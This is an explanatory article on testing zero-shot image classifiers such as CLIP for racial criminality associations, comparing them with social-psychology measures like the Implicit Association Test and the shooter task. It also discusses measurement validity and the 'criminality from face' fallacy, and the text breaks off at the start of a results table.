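# Measuring racial criminality associations in zero-shot image classifiers with tests from social psychology

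## What is being measured, and how a zero-shot classifier assigns labels

Social psychologists measure how strongly people link race with crime or danger, mostly with timed tasks. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words and pictures into paired categories, and researchers treat slower sorting when a pairing goes against a stereotype as evidence of an association. In the shooter task, people decide quickly whether to "shoot" targets who vary in race and may or may not be armed. More recently, researchers have run comparable tests on image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. They have concentrated on zero-shot classifiers, which sort images into labels the user supplies at the time of use, without training on those labels. For example, a user can give one a photograph of a face and the labels "criminal" and "doctor", and see which label scores higher.

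A person who is slower to pair Black faces with harmless objects than with weapons seems to show the same stereotype as a classifier that labels a Black man's portrait "criminal", but the two are scored differently. The person's score is a difference in milliseconds, while the classifier's comes from comparing a picture with a handful of phrases. To judge whether the scores are comparable, we need to know how the classifier arrives at its label.

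### How a CLIP-style model assigns a label

Researchers usually run the machine tests on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Other groups have since trained many models to the same design. A CLIP-style model has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, measures how close their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

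OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. Each training step takes 32,768 of these pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, just over a billion combinations. It then adjusts both encoders to make the true pairs more similar and the mismatched pairs less similar. The embedding of the word "criminal" therefore results from training on the pictures and captions that people had posted, not from a definition that someone supplied.

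To classify a photograph, a user first puts each label into a sentence, such as "A photo of a criminal." Single words are rare as captions on the web, and Radford and colleagues found that the sentence form alone raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark, by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging 80 differently worded sentences added another 3.5. The encoders then embed the photograph and the sentences, and the program computes one cosine similarity per label. Finally it multiplies the similarities by 100 and applies a function named softmax, which turns them into shares of a total of 1. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) sets out the calculation, which for a label c with similarity s_c among n labels comes to:

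share of c = e^(100·s_c) / (e^(100·s_1) + … + e^(100·s_n))

The model learned the factor of 100 during training. OpenAI capped it at 100 to keep training stable, and *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that the learned value ended at that cap.

Multiplying the similarities by 100 before the softmax turns a small difference between them into a large difference between the scores. For example, a portrait might have a similarity of 0.25 to "criminal" and 0.24 to "doctor". These correspond to angles of about 75.5 and 76.1 degrees, so the photograph is far from both phrases and almost equally far. After multiplication the similarities are 25 and 24, so the odds between the labels are e^(25−24), or about 2.72 to 1, and the softmax scores are about 73% for "criminal" and 27% for "doctor". Without the multiplication, the scores would be 50.2% and 49.8%. The 73% means only that "criminal" fits the photograph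 slightly better than "doctor" does, although both fit poorly. It is not the model's confidence that the man is a criminal.

Gaps of this size are ordinary. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) reports an average image–text similarity of 0.20 and a median margin of 0.005 between the correct label and the best wrong one, which would give a split of roughly 62 to 38 if there were only two labels. Small margins also make rankings easier to reverse. *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (2026) analyzed flower photographs whose label ranking switched under perturbation and found that the top two labels were only 0.21 degrees apart on average. Although that analysis used flowers rather than faces, the classifier calculates its rankings the same way for both.

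Adding a third label, "child", with a similarity of 0.26 changes the shares to 67% for "child", 24% for "criminal" and 9% for "doctor". The odds between "criminal" and "doctor" are still 2.72 to 1, because both shares are divided by the same total. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The top label, however, is now "child" instead of "criminal". Radford and colleagues saw this effect in practice when adding a "child" label sharply reduced the number of young people's photographs assigned to the crime labels "criminal", "thief" and "suspicious person".

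So the percentage of a group's photographs labelled "criminal" depends on the whole label list as well as the model. If adding a label moves more photographs of one race than of another out of "criminal", the racial gap changes, even though no face's similarity to the word "criminal" has changed. The result also depends on how the researcher counts. If three crime labels each have a similarity of 0.24 and "person" has 0.245, "person" ranks first with a 35% share. A researcher who counts only the top label records no crime label for that photograph, while one who adds up the shares records 65% for crime.

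Zero-shot classification is a forced choice between the offered labels. If the only labels were "criminal" and "doctor", even a photograph of a teapot would be assigned one of them. CLIP's training compares captions against each other, but some related models are trained differently. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes SigLIP, which learns to classify each image-caption pair separately as a match or not. A tester who takes SigLIP's highest-scoring label is still forcing a choice.

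### Three meanings of "racial criminality association"

People use the phrase for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A racial criminality association can mean three things. The first is a link in the model's stored representations, where the embeddings of Black faces lie closer to the embedding of "criminal" than those of White faces do. A researcher can check this from the similarities alone, without making the model pick a label. The second is a tendency in responses, where a classifier that must choose a label gives crime labels to one group more often. The third is a harmful decision by a deployed system, such as when a shop's camera software flags a customer and a guard follows him around. The same distinction applies to people. Someone may be slow at a sorting task, quick to press "shoot", or may call the police on a neighbour, and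 none of these guarantees the others.

*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) distinguishes intrinsic measures of bias in language models, which look for associations in embeddings, from extrinsic ones, which look for biased decisions on a task. Harms can be allocational, depriving people of resources or opportunities, or representational, spreading a demeaning picture of a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) argues that computer vision systems mostly risk representational harm, since organisations do not typically use them to hand out jobs or loans. That seems right for photo tagging but much less so for surveillance, where a label can lead directly to a stop or a search.

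One group can even have the stronger link to "criminal" while the other gets "criminal" as the response. Suppose group A's faces have a similarity of 0.25 to "criminal" and 0.26 to "doctor", and group B's have 0.24 and 0.23. Group A is closer to "criminal", but a classifier that must choose between the two labels assigns "doctor" to group A and "criminal" to group B.

How often the meanings lead to different results in practice depends on the steps between the embedding and the outcome. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compared associations in the embeddings of three models with the models' results in zero-shot searches, from image to text and from text to image. The rank correlation averaged 0.83 across 114 analyses. The study measured pleasantness and group membership, not crime, and some of the agreement is built in,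 because zero-shot search and the embedding test use the same similarities. Ghate and colleagues respond that the correlations differ between groups such as Black women and White men, which would not happen if the two measures were simply the same.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether bias in CLIP carries over to systems that developers build on it and train further. They started from 29 CLIP models with different levels of bias and trained systems on them to answer questions about images or write captions. In 28 correlation studies between the bias before and after this training, they found no consistent pattern. Their explanation is that the training makes the models' representations more alike, whatever the starting point. A CLIP model's embedding score is therefore a poor guide to what a captioning system built from it will write, though it is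 a decent guide to what that CLIP model will do as a zero-shot classifier.

### Why no face shows whether someone is a criminal

Testing a classifier's responses normally requires correct answers to compare them with, but there is no correct answer to whether a portrait shows a "criminal". Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) make this case in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* with five imagined photographs of one person: before any thought of crime, after forming the plan, after committing the crime, in prison, and after release. Labeling all five "criminal" implies that some people are born criminals. Applying the label only from the second photograph onward implies that an intention alters the face, and applying it only from the fourth onward implies that a conviction does. Whether an act is a crime also depends on which law applies, while the person's face stays the same. Marijuana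 use, for example, can be legal under a US state's law and illegal under federal law.

Hashemi and Hall nevertheless claimed 97% accuracy at telling criminals from non-criminals. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the "criminal" pictures were all police mugshots, which are taken on arrest and so don't prove any crime, and that all were digitised from prints with one model of camera. The other pictures came from five unrelated collections of photographs of live people, so a program could score very well by detecting which camera was used.

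To show how easily this happens, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate mugshots from web photographs using only the directions of edges in each image. It reached 95.86% accuracy. They then ran it on 689 portraits from a third collection. They expected almost none of the people pictured to have a conviction, but the classifier put 63% of them in the criminal class. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) places such work in the tradition of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face, which once helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation.

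When a zero-shot classifier labels an ordinary portrait "criminal", the label is unwarranted no matter who is pictured. Researchers can compare how often people of each race receive this label, but they cannot say that the model was more accurate for one race than for another.

### Six conditions for a valid test

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score reflects what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* and stressed that validity is a matter of degree. For tests of associations between race and crime, six conditions matter most. The first two concern the design of the task, and the other four concern how far the score can be trusted.

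1. Responses can be right or wrong. In the shooter task the target holds a gun or something harmless, so a researcher can count mistakes by race. That makes it possible to separate poor eyesight for guns from a readiness to see guns everywhere. A portrait with the label "criminal" allows no such separation.

2. The stimuli differ only in race. If the Black faces in a test come from darker or blurrier photographs, the score may reflect the photography. The choice of pictures can matter a lot: Ramos and colleagues found that the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole image set had the highest on pictures with guitars. The remedy is matched images, which differ in the depicted person's race and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Bordes and colleagues describe a version for gender, in which an image generator edits the person and leaves the background alone.

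3. The result does not hang on arbitrary wording. A finding that holds for "a photo of a criminal" and vanishes for "a picture of a felon" is a finding about a phrase. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, collects cases from language models, including moral judgements that shifted when "Case 1" became "(A)".

4. It repeats. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. With people, the check is to test them again. A fixed CLIP model gives essentially the same numbers for the same image and labels every time, so a rerun is uninformative, and the useful repetition is with new photographs or separately trained models.

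5. It agrees with other measures of the same thing. Agreement only helps if the other measure is sound, though. Jacobs and Wallach note that two scores for the risk of reoffending may well match because both treat arrests as if they were crimes. A score should also not track something different. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest checking a measure of demeaning text against measures of merely hostile text. The counterpart here is to try labels such as "rude" or "ugly": if they show the same racial gap as "criminal", the test has probably picked up general negativity, with nothing particular to crime.

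6. It predicts behaviour. For a person that means how they treat others, and for a classifier it means what a system does when somebody puts the model to use. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that ranked patients by expected cost in order to find the sickest. Black and White patients with the same score turned out not to be equally healthy.

A test that is valid for people is not automatically valid for a model. Wallach and colleagues warn against naively transferring instruments designed for humans, and hold that researchers must examine validity again in each new context. Lin sets a stricter requirement, measurement invariance, for comparing average scores between people and language models. It means that a given score must represent the same amount of the same thing in both. A delay of 50 milliseconds and a gap of 0.01 in cosine similarity have no common unit, so a claim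 that a classifier is more prejudiced than the average person would need evidence of measurement invariance even if both tests met all six conditions.

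## The Implicit Association Test in people

The IAT measures how much faster people sort things when one rule covers them all than when they have to switch between two. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) explain this with a thought experiment in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. Suppose you must say "hello" to male faces and "goodbye" to female faces, and do the same with male and female names. Mixing the faces and names makes the task no harder, because "hello" always means male. Now suppose you must say "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. Sorting only faces or only names is still easy, but when they are mixed you would have to slow down or make mistakes. How much you slow down indicates how strongly you link male names with male faces.

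### The race version, step by step

In the race version, participants sort first names common among Black or White Americans, together with pleasant and unpleasant words. One item at a time appears on a screen, and the participant presses a left or a right key as fast as possible. The original procedure has five steps:

| Step | Left key | Right key | Example items (left; right) |
|---|---|---|---|
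| 1 | Black | White | Latonya; Meredith |
| 2 | Pleasant | Unpleasant | lucky; poison |
| 3 | Black or pleasant | White or unpleasant | Jasmine, pleasure; Peggy, evil |
| 4 | White | Black | Courtney; Tia |
| 5 | White or pleasant | Black or unpleasant | Lauren, peace; Latisha, filth |

The score comes from comparing steps 3 and 5. Both steps use the same names and words and keep "pleasant" on the same key, but a different group shares that key in each. Half the participants start with the White-and-pleasant pairing instead, so that practice does not always favour the same pairing.

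Greenwald and colleagues gave this test to 26 White students at the University of Washington. On average, the students responded 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did, and only one student showed the opposite pattern. On a questionnaire, however, 19 of them had rated the two groups equally or Black people more favourably. Greenwald and colleagues concluded that the test may reveal preferences that people disavow.

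The experiment measured liking rather than a link between race and crime, but its 25 unpleasant words included "murder", "assault", "jail" and "kill" alongside "vomit" and "divorce". A student who linked Black names only with crime could therefore get the same score as one who disliked Black people in general.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. White students had probably met more people called Meredith than people called Latonya, and people tend to like what they know. Greenwald and colleagues reply that their participants also found flowers easier than insects to pair with pleasant words, and musical instruments easier than weapons, even though the insect and weapon words are more common in English. Familiarity therefore cannot explain every IAT result, but we cannot tell from this how much of the 179 milliseconds it explains. Later race tests often use faces instead of names.

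### Why time pressure and conflict matter

Nearly everyone agrees that "Latonya" belongs under Black and "poison" under unpleasant. In the experiment with flowers and insects, participants made errors on just under 5% of trials. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about a person's associations from the answers, so they have to look at how long the answers take.

The test makes people hurry because they could otherwise pause over each item to recall the rule, and those pauses would make any difference between the pairings hard to see. People in a hurry rely on whatever comes to mind first. If they already associate the two categories that share a key, they can treat them as one. If not, they first have to work out whether the item is a name or a word, which slows them down. Comparing the pairings matters just as much as the hurry, because a person's speed in a single pairing mostly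 shows how fast they read and press keys. The test therefore subtracts the response time in one pairing from the response time in the other.

The subtraction does not remove everything unrelated to race. Practice with one pairing interferes with the next, so a person with no preference would appear to mildly favor whichever racial group was paired with "pleasant" first. Extra practice trials reduce this effect. Santos, Do Bú and colleagues (2026) add in *Implicit association tests for all* that scores depend partly on how well people switch between rules, and that people can fake a result when a researcher tells them to.

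A CLIP-style model experiences neither time pressure nor conflict between responses, because it runs the same calculation whichever labels the user offers. The embedding association test therefore uses a difference in cosine similarity in place of a difference in response time.

### The D score

A raw difference in milliseconds exaggerates the associations of slow people. Someone who takes twice as long over everything will tend to show twice the difference between pairings without having a stronger association. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, dealt with this by dividing the difference by the spread of the person's own response times:

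D = (mean time in the slower-by-stereotype pairing − mean time in the other pairing) / standard deviation of the person's response times

Suppose a woman averages 850 ms when Black names share a key with pleasant words and 700 ms when White names do, and her response times have a standard deviation of 300 ms. Her D score is (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5. A man who takes twice as long might average 1,700 and 1,400 ms, with a standard deviation of 600 ms. His difference is 300 ms instead of 150, but his D score is also 0.5.

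D cannot exceed about 2, because the standard deviation is calculated across the trials of both pairings. If the woman took 850 ms on every trial of one pairing and 700 ms on every trial of the other, the standard deviation would be 75 ms, half the difference, and D would be 2. Any variation within a pairing lowers the score. Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021), in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, give the theoretical range as −2 to 2.

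The standard test now has seven blocks and 180 trials, with 20 practice trials and 40 test trials for each pairing. Researchers compute one D for the practice trials and another for the test trials, each with its own standard deviation, and average the two. They delete trials longer than 10 seconds and exclude anyone who responds in under 300 ms on more than 10% of trials. They score a wrong answer as the person's average time for correct answers in that block plus 600 ms, unless the program makes people correct their errors, which already adds to their response time.

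Greenwald and colleagues checked the new score, D, on several thousand race tests that visitors had taken on a public website. The raw difference in milliseconds had a correlation of 0.18 with a person's general slowness, while the correlation for D was close to zero. D also agreed better with what people said about their racial preferences, with a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.29 for the original scoring, which used logarithms of the times.

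### Versions about weapons and guilt

To measure a stereotype instead of a preference, researchers replace the pleasant and unpleasant words. Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) used a race-weapons IAT in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*. In this test, people sort pictures of weapons (a grenade, an axe, a cannon, a mace, a revolver, a rifle and a sword) and harmless objects (a bottle, a camera, a Coke, an ice cream, a phone, a Walkman and a wallet).

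The 1,445 volunteers who took this version had an average D of 0.32, so they were faster on average when Black people shared a key with weapons and White people with harmless objects. For someone whose response times have a standard deviation of 300 ms, that is a difference of 96 ms. The average was nearly as high as the 0.35 for the ordinary race test with good and bad words. But cannons and swords have little to do with street crime, so a link between Black people and these pictures is only loosely a link with criminality. Georgetown Law's *Implicit Racial Bias Studies Annotated Bibliography* (2025) lists a version about handguns that Ellyson and colleagues published in 2023, which covers both race and gender.

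Axt and colleagues also gave other volunteers a single-category version, with Black people, weapons and harmless objects but no White people. The average D was −0.11, meaning these volunteers were slightly faster when Black people shared a key with the harmless objects. The two results are compatible, because people may link Black people with weapons more than they link White people with weapons, and still link Black people with phones and wallets more than with guns. Axt and colleagues caution that zero is harder to interpret in a test with a single group.

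*Guilty by Implicit Racial Bias* (Levinson, Cai and Young, 2010) used a version of the test with the categories "guilty" and "not guilty". In the version that the software company Millisecond distributes, a positive D means that the pairings Black–guilty and White–not guilty are stronger than the reverse. Guilt is a judgement about a person, so this test is closer than the weapons test to the label "criminal". Its score is ambiguous, though, because someone who strongly links White people with innocence, and has no link either way for Black people, would also get a positive D. That difference matters a good deal for a defendant, since jurors are supposed to presume everyone innocent.

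### Reliability

The parts of a single IAT agree fairly well. Axt and colleagues split each test into quarters and found an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 would be perfect) of 0.77 for the weapons version and 0.81 for the race version. Other studies find less agreement. Santos and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the two halves of an IAT correlated at 0.57 to 0.74.

Agreement between one sitting and the next is much weaker. Across the topics Axt and colleagues studied, the scores of people who took the same IAT twice correlated at only 0.35. At that correlation, someone who scores higher than 84% of people the first time would be expected to score higher than about 64% the second time. Santos and colleagues conclude that a single IAT should not be used to diagnose an individual.

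Longer intervals between tests do not seem to make the race IAT less reliable. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) discusses a study that tested more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. The correlations between their race IAT scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.40, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for a simple rating of how warmly they felt toward each group.

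Averages over many people are much more reliable than single scores because random errors mostly cancel out. Individual scores on the weapons test had a standard deviation of 0.40, so the average of 0.32 across 1,445 people has a standard error of about 0.01. That average is precise for these volunteers, even though most of their individual scores would change on a second try. But the volunteers chose to visit a research website, so they do not represent any country's population.

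### Prediction of behaviour

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, dominate the debate about whether IAT scores predict how people treat others: Greenwald and colleagues (2009), Oswald and colleagues (2013), and Kurdi and colleagues (2019), the largest of the three. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* (Pennington, Ploszajski and colleagues, 2023) describes the effects as small and cites an estimate that IAT scores account for 1% to 8% of the variance in discrimination between groups, equivalent to correlations of about 0.10 to 0.28. The IAT predicts even less after controlling for what people report about themselves. Schimmack interprets the 2019 meta-analysis as showing that a perfectly reliable IAT would explain about 2% of the variance beyond self-report.

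Axt and colleagues avoided the problem of combining small studies by running one very large one. They drew on 206,290 sessions by 120,882 volunteers, covering ten topics from age to weapons with 25 outcomes each. Each session used one of four indirect measures:

| Measure | What participants do | Mean correlation with the 250 outcomes | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category IAT | Sort one group together with two kinds of attribute | 0.098 | 0.39 |
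| IAT | Sort two groups together with two kinds of attribute | 0.079 | 0.35 |
| Sorting paired features | Sort items that appear in pairs, such as a face with a word | 0.062 | 0.34 |
| Evaluative priming | Classify a word or picture just after seeing a group member | 0.028 | 0.13 |

The IAT's correlation of 0.079 with the outcome is tiny. If both measures follow a normal curve, a person with an above-median IAT score has about a 52.5% chance of also being above the median on the outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was somewhat higher for the race IAT, at 0.12, and somewhat lower for the weapons IAT, at 0.06.

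Poor reliability explains only part of this. If the underlying association does not change between sittings, a test with a retest correlation of 0.35 can correlate at most 0.59 (the square root of 0.35) with a perfectly measured outcome. Correcting for this limit raises the correlation of 0.079 to 0.13.

The choice of outcomes may better explain the IAT's poor performance. All 250 were answers to questions, such as whether a person supports a policy or how they expect to react to someone from the other group. People can control those answers in a way they cannot control a flinch or a hesitation, and Axt and colleagues acknowledge that the IAT might better predict faster, more automatic behaviour. For crime, the obvious behaviour to test is errors in the shooter task.

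Kurdi and colleagues argue that researchers have often used IATs that don't match the behaviour they are trying to predict. A general test of attitudes toward Black people, for example, is an imprecise way to predict a judgement about something specific. In four studies with 2,552 White Americans, they used an IAT about hair, which showed the same drawn faces of dark-skinned women with either straight or curly hair. Participants then judged a real legal case about discrimination against a Black woman because of her hair. In the last two studies, the hair IAT predicted support for her claim even after the researchers controlled for two questionnaires and an ordinary race IAT.

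This is good evidence that an IAT can add something to self-report, and the careful drawings make it more convincing. But the D score partly reflects something other than race, because participants also preferred straight hair when the drawings showed light-skinned women. The average D was 0.18 for those faces and 0.30 for the dark-skinned faces.

### What the scores measure

Greenwald and colleagues designed the IAT to measure implicit attitudes, meaning automatic evaluations whose influence a person may not notice. In their race experiment, the average correlation between the IAT and questionnaires was only 0.14, which they took as a sign that the two measured different things. In 2003, however, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji treated a higher correlation with questionnaires as evidence that the D score was the better measure. They defend this by analogy: height and weight are different, but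 height contributes to weight, so a more accurate ruler should raise the correlation between them. The analogy is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because low agreement with self-report counts as evidence that implicit attitudes are distinct and a rise in agreement counts as evidence that the test measures them well.

Schimmack argues that the IAT is a noisy measure of the same attitudes people report when asked, not of a distinct construct. If the IAT and other indirect tests all measured something that self-report misses, they should correlate more strongly with one another than with self-report. In the race data he reanalysed, however, the IAT correlated 0.24 with evaluative priming and 0.31 with self-report. He estimates that only about 20% of the variance in race IAT scores is valid. On the blog Replication Index, he adds that race IAT scores and self-reports are highly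 correlated once he corrects for measurement error.

Schimmack's critics Vianello and Bar-Anan fitted their own statistical model to the same data. In their model, implicit racial attitudes predicted contact between the races beyond what explicit attitudes predicted, with a coefficient of −0.12. In Schimmack's model, the same coefficient is 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and he maintains that his model is simpler and fits better. The effect is at best fragile, since two reasonable models of the same data disagree about whether it exists.

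Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham questioned whether he was criticizing the right view, arguing that many researchers never thought of implicit and explicit evaluation as unrelated, and that attitudes arise from persons and situations together. According to Pennington and colleagues, others say that an association can be automatic without being unconscious. That would fit with evidence that people can predict their own IAT results quite accurately. This position is easier to defend than the original one, but it means giving up the idea that the test reveals attitudes people don't know they have.

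To find out what the race IAT measures, Pennington and colleagues compared it with tests of imitation, perspective-taking and emotion recognition, which are all supposed to measure quick social processes. In two experiments, with 226 and 237 students, the IAT was related to none of these tests, only to self-reported empathy with other people's positive emotions. The imitation test, however, had a reliability of only 0.16 in the first experiment, so it could hardly have been related to anything.

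On balance, Schimmack's argument is strong when applied to individual scores on the race IAT, but the hair studies are the best reason not to extend it to every IAT.

If people can hold associations that their answers conceal, a model's embeddings might likewise link Black faces with crime while its outputs look harmless. This mismatch is unlikely in a zero-shot classifier, which computes its labels from the same embedding similarities that would reveal the link, although a competing label can still hide it. The concern makes more sense for a system that developers have trained further to write polite captions.

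If Schimmack is right, researchers have less reason to borrow an indirect test and should study the labels directly. The random error in IAT scores also has no equivalent in a fixed model. But a researcher who claims that a model has a hidden association should follow his method and show that different indirect tests of the model correlate more strongly with each other than with its ordinary outputs.

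### Persons, cultures and the "bias of crowds"

A third group of researchers thinks the IAT works, but that it measures people's surroundings more than the people themselves. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg found that the average IAT scores of US states are much more stable than the scores of individuals. They proposed that scores mostly reflect the situation people are in, including the stereotypes around them, and called this the "bias of crowds". On this view, a person's score can change from day to day while the average still reflects the conditions where they live.

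However, stable state averages do not prove that the associations belong to places, because the averages would be just as stable if the associations belonged to the people who live there. Suppose the true state averages have a standard deviation of 0.03 on the D scale, and 10,000 people per state take the test. If individual scores vary as widely as on the race IAT, the averages from two such surveys would have a correlation of about 0.98 because the errors cancel out. Rae and Greenwald hold that implicit attitudes very probably belong to people more than to the situations they are in.

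The medical students' results support Rae and Greenwald. The students' circumstances changed a great deal between the first year of medical school and the second year of residency, but the correlation over the whole period (0.40) was no lower than over the first part of it (0.37). If scores depended mainly on the situation, the correlation should have dropped. A better test would be to follow people who move to another region and see whether their scores drift toward the average there.

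An individual's IAT score may reflect the person's own attitude or just their knowledge of what society thinks. Someone who knows the stereotype that Black men are dangerous, but rejects it, may still be slowed down by it. On Replication Index, Schimmack suggests that the race IAT activates cultural stereotypes in this way, and so exaggerates how much White Americans prefer their own group. Nosek and Hansen, in *The associations in our heads belong to us*, tested whether scores reflect cultural knowledge, using 158 samples and 107,709 people. IAT scores were related to people's own stated attitudes, and those attitudes accounted for the relationship between the scores and cultural knowledge. This counts against the idea that differences between people's scores come mainly from cultural knowledge. But a stereotype everyone knows could still shift every score by the same amount, since a uniform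 shift would leave the correlations unchanged.

One might expect a model to pick up such a uniform shift from its training data. CLIP's training images and captions come from a very large number of people. If the bias-of-crowds view is right, the natural human comparison for its score is a population average, and calling the model "more prejudiced than the average person" is the wrong comparison. The distinction between knowing a stereotype and endorsing it also has no clear counterpart in a CLIP-style model, because training does not separate captions that express a stereotype from captions that report or criticise one.

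The people who post the captioned pictures used to train a model are not a representative sample of any country, though, and they photograph and caption some events far more than others. A collection with many news photographs of arrests could link a group with crime more strongly than the people of any state do. A single model also gives only one score, like a survey of a single state, so researchers would need to compare models trained on different collections of pictures and captions to find out whether such scores follow the culture in the training data.

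## Weapon-identification and shooter tasks in people

Researchers learn little from the answers people give in an IAT. In two other tasks, people must quickly decide whether an object is a gun, which is harder. In the weapon identification task, participants see a face and then sort the next picture as a gun or a tool. In the shooter task, they see a man holding something and press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In both tasks, researchers can mark each response right or wrong and check whether the mistakes depend on race. Black and White people appear with guns equally often, so race doesn't help participants find the right answer.

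Both tasks followed the killing of Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man whom four New York police officers shot in February 1999 after mistaking his wallet for a gun. Rivera-Rodriguez, Sherwood and colleagues (2021) write in *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* that the case led social psychologists to investigate whether racial stereotypes affect how people identify objects.

### The weapon identification task

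Keith Payne introduced the weapon identification task in 2001. *The Weapons Identification Task* (Rivers, 2017) describes the standard trial. A cross marks the center of the screen, and then a Black or White face appears for 200 milliseconds. A gun or a tool replaces the face for another 200 milliseconds, and then a meaningless pattern covers the object until the participant presses a key for "gun" or "tool".

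Payne ran two experiments of 192 trials per person. The 31 people in the first had no deadline, and they identified guns faster, and tools more slowly, after seeing Black faces than after seeing White ones. The 32 people in the second experiment had to answer within half a second, and they mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Black faces than after seeing White ones.

To find out why, Payne used a method called process dissociation. It assumes that people sometimes manage to answer according to the object, and otherwise fall back on an automatic leaning towards "gun" or "tool". Two quantities follow from the share of guns and the share of tools that a person calls "gun":

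control = P("gun" | gun) − P("gun" | tool)

automatic bias = P("gun" | tool) / (1 − control)

For example, a woman might call 80% of guns and 30% of tools "gun" after Black faces, and 75% and 25% after White faces. Her control is 0.5 in both cases, but her automatic bias is 0.6 after Black faces and 0.5 after White ones. *Best laid plans* (2002), a later paper by Payne and two colleagues, reports this kind of pattern, in which race affected only the automatic bias. Time pressure reduced control, so more responses depended on the bias. Drawing people's attention to race also made the bias stronger, even when they were told to avoid using race.

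In *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, Lundberg, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested 182 students on 288 trials each, with a deadline of 500 milliseconds. By their estimates, students identified guns about 4% faster after Black faces than after White ones, and tools about 4% more slowly. The odds of calling a tool a gun were 26% higher after a Black face, and the odds of calling a gun a tool were 32% higher after a White face. The results were similar for men who looked about 28 and men who looked about 68.

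All the men in these photographs, Black and White, were prisoners in Florida, but the two sets of images were not perfectly matched. In a pilot study, students rated the Black men's faces as more masculine, which might account for part of the effect.

Rivers pooled earlier experiments and found average effects equivalent to correlations of 0.33 for response times and 0.45 for errors. Two checks found no sign of selective publication. Rivers then repeated Payne's experiments with new faces and objects, using 42 students for response times and 40 for errors, and found the race effect again. Only 17% of the students were White, so the effect does not seem to be confined to White people. The effect does not always appear, though. Rivera-Rodriguez and colleagues put students into an angry or a neutral mood before the task, and the race of the face affected neither their speed nor their accuracy.

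### The shooter task

Joshua Correll, Bernadette Park, Charles Judd and Bernd Wittenbrink published the shooter task in 2002. It looks like a simple video game. One or more background scenes, such as parks and city streets, appear for unpredictable lengths of time. Then a man appears in the last scene, holding either a handgun or a harmless object such as a wallet or phone. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) describes a version with 20 men, ten Black and ten White. Each appears twice with a gun and twice with a harmless object, so his face and build cannot explain why people treat him differently when he is armed. The Black men and the White men are still different individuals, however.

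Participants earn or lose points on every trial:

| | Press "shoot" | Press "don't shoot" |
|---|---|---|
| Man is armed | +10 | −40 |
| Man is unarmed | −20 | +5 |

Correll's group meant these payoffs to resemble an officer's situation, where missing a gun may be fatal. They encourage people to shoot. If p is the probability that the man is armed, shooting earns 10p − 20(1 − p) points on average, and not shooting earns −40p + 5(1 − p). Shooting is better when p is above one third. This threshold is the same for Black and White targets, so the payoffs alone give no reason to treat them differently.

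The deadline is usually 630 or 850 milliseconds, and people who miss it lose points. In the 2002 experiments and many later ones, race tended to affect errors under the shorter deadline and response times under the longer one. Pleskac and colleagues analysed examples of both. With 630 milliseconds, 108 White students shot 31% of the unarmed Black men and 28% of the unarmed White men. They failed to shoot 22% of the armed Black men and 24% of the armed White men. With 850 milliseconds, another 56 White students were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and slower to press "don't shoot" for unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. But they made fewer errors with unarmed Black men than with unarmed White men, so a researcher who looked only at mistaken shootings would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

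### Sensitivity and criterion

A person can shoot too many unarmed men for two reasons: because he cannot tell guns from phones, or because he is quick to shoot whatever he sees. Signal detection theory separates them. It calls the share of armed men he shoots the hit rate, and the share of unarmed men he shoots the false alarm rate. From these it calculates his sensitivity (d′) and his criterion (c):

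d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the participant distinguishes armed from unarmed men better. A lower c means the participant shoots more readily, whether or not the man is armed.

Burd, Burrow and Guyll (2024), in *Pulling away from the trigger*, gave 521 students the 2002 task with the 630-millisecond deadline:

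| Target | Shot when armed | Shot when unarmed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
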